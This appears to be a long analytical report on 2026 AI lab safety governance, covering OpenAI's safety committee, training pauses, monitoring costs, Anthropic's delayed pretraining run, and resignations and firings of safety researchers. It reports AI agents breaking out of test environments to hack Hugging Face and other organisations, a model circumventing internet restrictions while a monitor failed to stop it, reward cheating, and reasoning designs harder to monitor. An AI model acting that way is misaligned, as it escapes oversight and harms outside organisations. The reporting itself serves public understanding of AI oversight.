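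The board's committee is stronger. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reported that it began in May 2024 under Sam Altman. The chief executive was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions. That September, OpenAI made the committee independent under Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist, and gave it authority, alongside the full board, to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns.

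The committee's weakness is that it relies on executives to brief it on the safety tests for major releases, and directors can't delay a model over a problem they haven't heard about. OpenAI also promised the committee regular contact with its safety and security teams, which could fix this if executives don't choose which staff attend. There is no publicly known case of the committee overruling the leadership. It may have agreed with every launch, or it may settle its objections in private.

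Ordinary employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, except where the details are highly sensitive, and can report suspected breaches of the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so all of these powers may change.

### Features that matter more than a name

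Access and the power to stop work matter most, and each is weak without the other. NASA's safety staff were present but couldn't produce an analysis to rival the engineers'. OpenAI's directors can delay a launch but see mostly what executives show them. To be useful, an objector needs early versions of the model, its training records, and the power to hold up a decision until someone has answered her.

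In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a similar rule for research runs rather than launches. When its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams together. If the teams can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the run. Doubt is therefore enough to pause a run, whereas the Columbia engineers' doubts about the shuttle's wing did not get them the pictures they wanted. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face.

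The rule would work much the same whether the safety staff reported to Glaese or to the board. It is harder to apply to a launch, where a false alarm could lose the lab weeks of revenue instead of a few hours of computing. A lab could still require a written answer to every severe finding before release, and let someone outside research decide whether the answer is good enough.

The power to approve a restart matters as much as the power to stop a run. In July, OpenAI paused its hacking tests but resumed them before anyone in charge understood what the agents had been doing. The company says it is now writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can allow it to continue.

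A safety unit also needs its own budget, because staff who dispute a test result but can't repeat the test have to accept the developers' explanation. At an AI lab, that budget has to cover chips as well as salaries. OpenAI's framework leaves the funding of safeguards to the leadership, much as NASA's safety organisation depended for money on the programme it was supposed to check.

The reporting line matters mainly when people disagree. Safety staff inside a research team can do good work for years under a manager who listens. If the manager doesn't listen, they need a way to take their concerns to someone else, and the manager shouldn't control their pay if they do. A team's name matters least, although it helps outsiders notice when nobody is responsible for a duty any more.

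A lab could meet these conditions with nearly all its safety staff inside research. Kolter counted roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI. Even ten of them would probably protect the company better than a large Preparedness team that could only give advice, if those ten worked outside the research reporting line, had their own chips and had the right to take disputes to the board.

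## Moving capability staff and computing power to safety work

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both moved engineers from other work to making their models and computers safer, and both held back training runs. OpenAI acted after its models had attacked other companies. Anthropic announced its changes about three months later and says no incident prompted its delay. Nearly every report of these moves is based on a company blog post, an essay or an interview, so most of the figures come from the companies themselves.

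### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face and four unnamed services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that hundreds of agents took part and that nobody noticed at first.

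OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon allowed some code to run under tighter restrictions, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and delayed its largest planned run for longer.

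Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, attributes the pause to the July attack and to the tests of 7 August that led OpenAI to warn about Astra's hacking abilities. Astra had no part in the attack. The dates suggest that the attack mattered more. OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense on 18 August, so it had probably begun by 4 August, before those test results. The test results may better explain why the largest run stayed on hold.

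Reinforcement learning was the obvious stage of training to stop, because the model attempts tasks repeatedly, often with tools and a computer to run programs on, and so has many chances to get around its restrictions. OpenAI already counted these runs among its riskiest work because they give a capable model access to tools, networks and sensitive systems.

OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests, other research, and work on products for customers, Fortune reports. But it moved safety and alignment experiments into its rebuilt environments first, so capability experiments that needed the same protection had to wait. This temporarily gave safety researchers priority, which the Superalignment team had rarely had. It is unclear whether the largest training run has begun, or when.

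### What the monitoring costs

OpenAI's monitoring used to focus on frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal use of frontier models, and it didn't cover every run in which a model used tools. The August rules cover all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, they cover every use with tools. To limit costs, the most expensive automated investigators examine only what cheaper detectors flag.

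OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, though the figure varies substantially with the work. Inference means running a model to get its output, which is only part of what happens in training. If a reinforcement learning run used 70% of its compute for the model's attempts at tasks and 30% for updating the model afterwards, monitoring the attempts would add 0.2 × 70% = 14% to the run's compute. The 70/30 split is invented, but at the 20% rate any split would add less than 20% to the total.

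According to Constantin, OpenAI says it won't bill customers for the monitoring, so it has to pay for it itself. Unlike the cost of a pause, this cost recurs with every run and grows as the company runs more models. If OpenAI keeps the rules, monitoring could take more compute over the years than the two-week pause did.

According to some reports, 5 to 10% of OpenAI's compute moved to safety. An OpenAI statement giving that figure is hard to find, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told Stratechery only that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment". Monitoring alone could account for 5 to 10% if the monitored inference made up 25 to 50% of everything OpenAI ran. That is possible, but OpenAI hasn't published how much of its compute the monitored inference uses, so the claim is best treated as unconfirmed.

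### A quarter of OpenAI's production engineers

The report that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security comes from an interview with Brockman that Stratechery published just after Astra's launch. He advised every company to treat its own security as an emergency before an attack happens, and said OpenAI had done this itself when it "took 25% of our production engineers and put them to securing ourselves".

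He didn't say how many people that was or how long they would stay, and he didn't define "production engineers". The term usually means people who keep a company's live services running, so probably few of them had been training models. If so, OpenAI moved them from running products to securing the company, and the 25% is weak evidence of how many capability researchers changed jobs or how many people joined alignment research.

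In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman describes the security effort these engineers would have joined. OpenAI uses its models to check new code, sort security alerts and search its systems for routes an attacker could take. Its engineers also strengthen ordinary protections, such as isolating networks and restricting access. Brockman also admits that OpenAI had underestimated its models' ability to carry out real cyberattacks.

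His interviewer asked why OpenAI hadn't done this sooner, since it had warned about such models in February. Brockman replied that weaker models would have found and fixed much less. He added that early in 2026 some of the company's best engineers had built a new sandbox designed to be as secure as cloud computing allowed. His reply only partly answers the question. Astra is better at finding obscure flaws, but OpenAI could have used the models it already had to check whether its hacking tests were properly sealed off. Brockman also didn't say whether those tests ran in the new sandbox, which protects only the work that the company moves into it.

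### Anthropic's delayed training run

In August, while OpenAI was describing its pause, Anthropic said it had no need to slow down. On 30 November, its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the industry had to slow down enough to get through "this most treacherous stretch of the journey" safely. He also listed steps that Anthropic had taken alone.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* gives the fullest account of the staffing. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) gives the same numbers and describes the larger move as still under way.

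Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company had decided to require better alignment and security for its next generation than it had at the time. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

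OpenAI had worried about what its models might do during reinforcement learning. Anthropic gave alignment and the security of the model's weights as its two main reasons for delaying an earlier stage. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without Anthropic's filters or account checks. Because the company can't get a stolen copy back, it makes sense to finish the secure computers before the weights exist.

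Amodei called the delay proactive and wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused it. However, Anthropic had announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations, which its staff discovered by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Amodei's statement can still be accurate, since a company may raise its standards after recent incidents without any one of them forcing it to.

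The essay also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The wait doesn't apply to security, alignment and safety work once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Safety researchers will therefore have a better assistant than capability researchers during the wait, which shifts some of the benefit of AI labour to safety without reassigning staff.

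### The share of staff who moved

If "dozens" means between 30 and 100, Anthropic's two groups add up to roughly 130 to 200 people. The company hasn't published a count of its technical staff, so any estimate of the groups' share of that staff depends on an assumption about its size. Anthropic had 5,300 employees in total at the end of September, according to its prospectus.

| Assumed comparison group | Size | If 130 moved | If 200 moved |
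|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | 5,300 | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Technical staff, if they are half the company | 2,650 | 4.9% | 7.5% |
| Research staff, if they are 12% of the company | 636 | 20% | 31% |

The 12% figure is the share of Anthropic's job vacancies in March that were in research, which may differ from research's share of existing staff. Some of the people who moved probably held engineering jobs outside research, so the estimate in the bottom row is likely too high. A reasonable guess is that the move involved 5 to 10% of technical staff, most of whom were still moving when Amodei wrote.

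The effect on safety work could be much larger, since another 130 to 200 people would more than double the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai found in March. If that count was too low, as Anthropic said, the percentage increase would be smaller.

How much compute moved with these people is unknown. The company's last published figure, for a week in July, put safety at about 6% of its research compute. Alignment researchers can't do much without compute, although engineers repairing security flaws need less of it. Nobody can convert Brockman's 25% into a headcount because OpenAI hasn't said how many production engineers it has.

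### Capability teams closed for business reasons

No frontier lab is publicly known to have closed a capability department for the sake of safety. OpenAI paused some training, and Anthropic postponed a run and moved people out of teams that still exist.

Labs break up capability teams for commercial reasons. In 2025 Meta reorganised its AI staff to build strong models sooner. In August it dissolved its AGI Foundations group, which had worked on its Llama models, and divided the staff among other groups. In October it cut about 600 AI jobs, telling employees that a smaller organisation would make decisions faster.

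OpenAI has also moved staff in response to competition. The Information reported that when Google's AI was doing well, OpenAI shifted people to improve ChatGPT and image generation. By early 2026, people familiar with the company considered the teams behind its Sora video generator and DALL·E image generator short of resources, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*. They said researchers had to compete for computing credits and executives' approval. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, denied that long-term research was suffering and told The Irish Times that it still received most of the company's compute and investment (*OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, 2026).

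These teams lost people or chips because managers expected a better return elsewhere. A lab that closed its pretraining department for safety would give up the return from pretraining, and would find it hard to rebuild the team if it reversed the decision. Closure would therefore be a far more convincing commitment than a six-week delay.

Laying off a pretraining department might not reduce the total amount of capability work in the world, because pretraining specialists are scarce and a rival could hire the whole department within weeks. Reassigning them to safety work keeps them at the company and away from capability work for as long as the reassignment lasts, but a manager can reverse it as quietly as it was made.

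### Which skills carry over

The teams Anthropic drew on are useful for safety in different ways. Reinforcement learning engineers design the tasks and rewards that shape a model's behaviour, so they know how to find rewards that a model can earn by cheating. OpenAI partly blamed the attack on this kind of flaw. Pretraining engineers know what is in the data and how to change it. Inference engineers build the systems that run models, where monitors have to work. Mathur reports that Anthropic is strengthening its reinforcement learning tasks and pretraining data to improve alignment, and is checking major new algorithms for safety before using them in training.

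Skill at running large experiments helps less with open questions, such as how a model will behave in situations unlike its training. People new to these questions may slow experienced colleagues for the first few months, and Anthropic wanted results by January. Security repairs and better training tasks are much more likely to be ready by then.

There is also a good argument that the distinction between the two kinds of researcher matters less than it seems. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's practical progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been "very intertwined" with general progress in AI. For example, researchers could monitor a model's written reasoning only once they had built models that reason. On this view, people who understand how the strongest models learn are well placed to find the next safety method.

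Some engineers reassigned to safety may still make models more capable. A training task that a model can't cheat on is safer, and it also teaches the model more, because the model has to solve the problem to earn the reward. An engineer who fixes tasks that models can cheat on is counted as alignment staff but also helps improve the next model. Capability work therefore probably loses less than you would expect from the number of transfers.

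The seniority of the staff who move to safety work may matter more than their number. Superalignment had more trouble getting compute after it lost the one leader with enough influence to secure it. A former head of a training team knows whom to ask for chips, and colleagues will find it harder to dismiss that person's objections as a misunderstanding of the model. It is unclear whether Anthropic's senior leaders will run safety projects or only advise on them.

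### How much of the work is security

Brockman's quarter of production engineers went entirely to security. Anthropic named four areas for its reassigned staff but hasn't published how many people went to each. Most of the results it could report by November were also in security. According to Mathur, it had built tightly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, found and fixed more than 18,000 flaws in its internal systems, and begun replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helps write.

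The count of 18,000 flaws is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were. Amodei wrote that the number was typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. One of OpenAI's models took about 15 minutes to find 13 problems with Brockman's simple personal website, many of them probably harmless on their own. Since AI now does much of the searching, a large count is weak evidence of how much staff time Anthropic put into the work.

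Security can improve safety by keeping dangerous models away from criminals and hostile governments, and by stopping a misbehaving model from reaching other computers. It doesn't change what the model tries to do, so a company that secures its clusters but learns nothing new about alignment has to rely on containment for as long as it runs that model.

Security is also the kind of safety work a lab would most want to do anyway. Anthropic plans to move more research into its restricted clusters to protect its algorithmic secrets, which competitors would want as much as foreign spies would. Getting some commercial protection doesn't make the work less useful to the public, but it does mean the company gives up less by moving many engineers to security than by moving the same number to alignment research.

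### How far capability work slowed

During the pause, in August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, according to the company. OpenAI links the rise over 2026 to its researchers' growing use of coding agents. The figure is imperfect evidence that experiments didn't become rarer, because the average can rise when fewer people are running experiments, and it counts a small test the same as a huge training run. Still, it fits the company's account that it stopped its riskiest training and let much of its other research continue.

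OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, so the pause cannot have delayed that model by more than a few weeks. The pause may have delayed the company's largest training run by much longer.

The length of Anthropic's delay is clearer, but its effect is uncertain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In the model, putting off one pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

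The estimate is small because Anthropic postponed one run but continued its research. Its staff can keep developing better methods during the six weeks and use them when the run begins. They can also use the spare chips for other experiments, or for more reinforcement learning on existing models. According to UA.News, Amodei acknowledges in a note to his essay that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the delay, though by no means all of it.

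Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect, provided Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. It would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The effect builds up because the wait applies to every new frontier model. Anthropic's autumn releases came 48 days apart, on 22 September and 9 November. If it finished a frontier model every 48 days, its newest one would be unavailable for capability research for 14 of every 48 days, or 29% of the time. Researchers could still use the previous model, so the total delay is much shorter than the sum of the waits.

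These estimates come from a speculative model with wide uncertainty, so comparing the two measures is more useful than the number of days. The estimates also cover only how soon dangerous AI arrives. If the six weeks let Anthropic finish securing its clusters before it has new weights to protect, the delay will have been worthwhile even if capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it.

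It is unclear whether the moves will last. OpenAI intended its pause to be temporary, and Brockman's comparison with an emergency suggests that the production engineers will eventually return to their old work. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced a return date or promised that the transfers are permanent. Anthropic calls its waiting period an experiment, though Amodei said it might grow longer. New clusters and monitoring rules will probably outlast the staffing changes, because other teams will come to depend on them.

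### Self-interest and the cost of slowing down

Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the most detailed case against taking Anthropic's delay at face value. It points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see training start in January. Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Meanwhile, the company released its new commercial models on schedule, including two just before its shares began trading on 19 November.

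Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus of 26 October that it had "recently" put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights. It listed the delay among the risks to the business. Five weeks later Amodei presented the same decision to the public as an example of responsible conduct.

The prospectus also supports Anthropic's account. A false statement in it could bring legal trouble, so even the critic believes the company did move some staff or computing power. Anthropic disclosed the delay before the shares went on sale, when news of slower progress could have lowered their price.

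Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI. The rise is poor evidence that investors welcomed the delay, because funds that track MSCI's stock indexes had to buy the shares that day. But it doesn't suggest that the market expected the six-week delay to cost the company much.

On LessWrong, one reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause might be an ordinary gap between runs, with Anthropic having finished pretraining one set of models and already planning to spend the time on post-training. Another replied that employees would probably expose such a blatant deception. A separate comment pointed out that Anthropic was also making other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Those moves count against the suspicion, since a lab wouldn't need to reassign senior technical leaders during an ordinary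 gap between runs.

OpenAI met similar suspicion in August, when a commenter under *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* pointed to the company's finances. A lab that is short of money could have a reason to present cheaper training as caution. This doesn't fit OpenAI's behaviour very well, because it added expensive monitoring, rebuilt its research environments and launched Astra soon afterwards. A more plausible selfish motive is rescuing its reputation after the attack, which would also have been a good reason to make the repairs.

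Both companies say their costs were high. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the compute for investigating the attack alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. At about that time, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, or $15 million in a little over three hours. The compute for the investigation was therefore a small expense. The larger one would have been the engineers' time and the postponed training, for which no public figure exists.

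Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab with a three-month lead would lose about half of it. By Lifland's estimate, the real loss is probably much smaller, since research continues. Amodei can't easily claim both that the delay was a major sacrifice and that continuing research will recover a good part of it, although each claim is partly true.

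Amodei also has an answer to the charge that he seeks publicity, because his strategy depends on publicity. He argues that when a lab becomes known for a responsible practice, it attracts recruits and customers, and its rivals copy the practice to win them back. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If he is right, a delay does more good when it is widely known.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that rivals sometimes copy good practices and that Anthropic sometimes makes real short-term sacrifices to do the right thing. But he objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which draws its rivals into the race. He considers even Anthropic's safety standard woefully inadequate, so rivals copying it would not make up for the extra speed. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely and promises that Anthropic would stop if it changed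 its mind, but thezvi finds no explanation in Amodei's essay of how the company would realise it was wrong.

The events of 2026 give Amodei's theory limited support. OpenAI said in August that it would "act unilaterally" until the industry agreed on shared standards, and in September Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Anthropic had seen no need for a slowdown that summer, but announced its own in November. It may have been following OpenAI, or responding to the same alarming models, including its own. The evaluator METR had found that these models were improving about twice as fast as a year before. In January, Anthropic will have to decide whether to start training or extend the delay, after its competitors have had six more weeks to catch up.

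## Resignations, dismissals and internal objections

In late July 2026, about three weeks before OpenAI announced its pause in training, more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter about slowing AI development. This was a fairly safe way to object because some of their bosses also signed. An employee who objects alone can argue inside the company, go to the board, speak publicly or leave.

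### What it costs to object

An employee who objects to a decision gives up the least by arguing with her managers. She keeps her pay, her shares and her access to unreleased models, and she may change the decision before anyone outside the lab hears of it. But if her managers don't listen, she has used up goodwill that she will need the next time she objects.

Taking an objection to the board is riskier than raising it with managers, because it bypasses the people who decide the employee's future. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, says the company fired him on a pretext in 2024 after he took security concerns to the board. Woo and Palazzolo reported at the time, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, that OpenAI had dismissed him and a colleague, Pavel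 Izmailov, over alleged leaks. The reporters could not establish what the two men had allegedly leaked.

Employees who speak publicly can usually give their opinion of the danger, but not the test results or memos that might persuade an outsider, because those are confidential. Even much smaller disclosures can worry people. Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) reports that an applicant who described Anthropic's job interview to a reporter asked for anonymity for fear of losing future work.

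Leaving can be expensive because labs pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, over time, and people who leave give up any unvested shares. Anthropic's employees held $232 billion of shares when it went public, or about $44 million each on average, though early staff hold far more than recent ones. Someone who has stayed for years keeps most of her shares when she leaves, while a newcomer may leave with none.

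Safety researchers who leave a lab also lose access to its next model, so what they know is soon out of date. They can no longer object to the next launch from inside the lab.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used to require departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or disclose the agreement if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. This requirement was in place by 2019. For many of these employees, the shares were most of their pay.

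Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who later estimated OpenAI's safety headcount, refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that he expected to lose his equity and said he gave it up to be free to criticise the company. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox in May 2024, the week Jan Leike resigned. Sam Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company soon released most former employees from the agreement.

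In August 2024 Kokotajlo, by then free to criticise OpenAI, and William Saunders, another former employee, wrote to the sponsor of a Californian AI safety bill. They said OpenAI's complaints about the bill did "not seem in good faith" (Fortune, 2024).

OpenAI may have kept some financial leverage over former employees. The pseudonymous writer Gwern claimed that in July 2025 the company could still stop them from selling vested shares. It is unclear whether this remained true a year later, when several employees resigned publicly.

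### Four resignations in 2026

Two of the four people whose resignations drew most attention in 2026 worked on safety, and two on capability.

| Person | Company | Date of leaving | Work | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February | Safety | Wanted a life closer to his values |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September | Capability | Companies are racing towards self-improving AI |
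| David Robinson | OpenAI | About the start of October | Safety | The company's culture isn't careful enough |
| Shaya Zarkesh | Anthropic | About August | Capability | Doubts that Anthropic makes the world better |

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team. In two years there, he studied why models flatter users, developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and helped deploy them. In his resignation letter, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns*, he warned that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises. He planned to return to Britain and perhaps study poetry.

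Sharma's only complaint about Anthropic in his resignation letter was that its staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", which he wrote that he had also seen in himself and in society. He gave no example, and the complaint is too general to be strong evidence against Anthropic. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* mocked the letter, which had footnotes and ended with a poem. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly.

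That same week, Zoë Hitzig wrote in the New York Times that she had resigned from OpenAI over advertising. The company had promised to label ads and keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers, but she feared it would abandon those promises, according to Tech Brew (2026).

Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, resigned in a post on X on 8 September, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of the Wall Street Journal's report, says he had moved to Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety and had found its efforts sincere. But he now thought no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

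Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that the researcher wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly." He thought OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

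Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called both companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, not fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that it would, because people who are racing "have to cut corners". His testimony is therefore mainly a forecast, from someone who had worked at Anthropic for only four months.

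He left Anthropic without any shares. Employees must stay six months before their first shares vest, and he left two months short of that, about ten weeks before the company went public. He criticised both Anthropic and OpenAI, although he still owned shares in OpenAI and so could have had a reason to damage Anthropic.

*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press. Two senior safety researchers who stayed at Anthropic replied on their own behalf and largely agreed with the researcher who resigned. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team,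 wrote that more senior employees were more worried.

Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026) notes that Dario Amodei said after Coxon's post that AI development had to slow down. Amodei had already signed the July letter, so Coxon can't have persuaded him of this. But the post drew more than 115 million views, which may have made a slowdown harder to put off.

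Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's routine practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. He thought this made failures inevitable, and that the failures were growing as models became more capable. He wrote that "the time for trial and error is over", which The Indian Express quoted in its headline, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

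He wanted labs to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he proposed that labs rely more on safety experts from other fields, and that they wait to build much more capable systems until new science lets them know how a model will behave when nobody is watching. He mentioned the Hugging Face attack and the September incident in which a model in training got round its internet restrictions. In the second case, OpenAI's monitor alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically.

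OpenAI replied that it was keeping its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra five days before the essay appeared, which gives the reply some substance. But one cancelled launch doesn't address Robinson's complaint, which was about how OpenAI works between such decisions.

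People who knew OpenAI well took Robinson seriously. thezvi quotes Joshua Achiam, the former head of Mission Alignment, calling the core of the critique "substantial and correct" and saying Robinson had not arrived with fixed opinions about existential risk. Miles Brundage regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment, which he thought had given people licence to be sloppy. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon disagreed, arguing that iterative deployment had been a great success and that if AI had become too dangerous to scale much further, the labs would have learned this from releasing models.

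Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, citing the essay, reports that Robinson had hired a public relations firm. He said the decision to speak was his alone. The firm's help may explain why so many people heard about his complaint, but it doesn't affect whether he was right.

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on reinforcement learning for models that operate computers, and rose to lead a research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published on 26 November and updated on 1 December, Zarkesh (2026) argues that Anthropic's good intentions lead it astray, because employees who think their company is the most responsible have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead and can justify almost any compromise that helps. They also, in Zarkesh's view, have a reason to think badly of competitors, since the case for racing weakens if OpenAI can be trusted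 too.

According to Zarkesh, Anthropic at first doubted whether it should do capability research. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually saw pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. The letter also mentions the pause commitment that Anthropic dropped from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and its reversal of a decision to stop offering "zero data retention", under which it doesn't keep customers' conversations.

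Zarkesh gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for delaying its next pretraining run, moving researchers to safety and admitting outside evaluators. Zarkesh still concludes in the letter that the company's overall effect is hard to justify, because it has sped up the race and its hostility to OpenAI and China has hindered cooperation. Coxon had also noticed what he called "excessive paranoia" about both.

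This is an insider's account of how colleagues reason, so outsiders can't easily check it, and Anthropic does not appear to have responded. The company could reply that a convenient belief may still be true. If its rivals really are less careful, the argument for staying ahead still holds, whatever makes employees want to believe it.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the time Robinson left, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack and published a detailed report in late August. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch bad behaviour.

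OpenAI was making it harder to monitor a model's reasoning. According to Fortune (2026), it had used a design known as "recurrent depth" or "looped Transformers" for part of Astra, in which the model passes information through the same layers several times before it writes anything. This saves computing power, but more of the reasoning can happen without appearing in the text. Balesni had publicly supported a proposal that the industry avoid such hidden reasoning, and Korbak had been raising concerns about monitoring for months.

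OpenAI first said that three unnamed people had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". The Wall Street Journal's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI added that the misconduct went beyond that, and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns.

The researchers gave their side on 8 October. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said the only reason OpenAI gave was the way he communicated with METR, and that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said "talking to METR was my job" and believed the real reason was his warnings about monitoring.

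Balesni's explanation was similar. OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), their letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

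Wang wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her over access to an executive's email, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*, which summarises TechCrunch. She said she had received the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it once she finished. She later opened a confidential email by accident in a phone app, she said, and told the executive soon afterwards.

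After their dismissals, the three also wrote and published a joint letter to members of OpenAI's board and to its safety committees. It asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to preserve the monitorability of its most capable models, to let its safety researchers keep talking openly with outside experts, and to set clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations. They said they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and had discussed their outside contacts with directors and senior executives. They denied being the source of an article in The Information about OpenAI's harder-to-monitor designs, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

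OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a note, which Financial Express reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They praised the researchers' work and agreed that monitorability needs a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. But they did not say what the breach was, and the company did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken.

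Some of the evidence fits OpenAI's account. The researchers say that every reason OpenAI gave them concerned the handling of information, and Wang confirms that she opened an email she shouldn't have seen. OpenAI had also tolerated a good deal of criticism. Korbak had earlier posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and "very happy" that it allowed him to say so. An employer may have legal reasons for not publishing what it learns about its staff.

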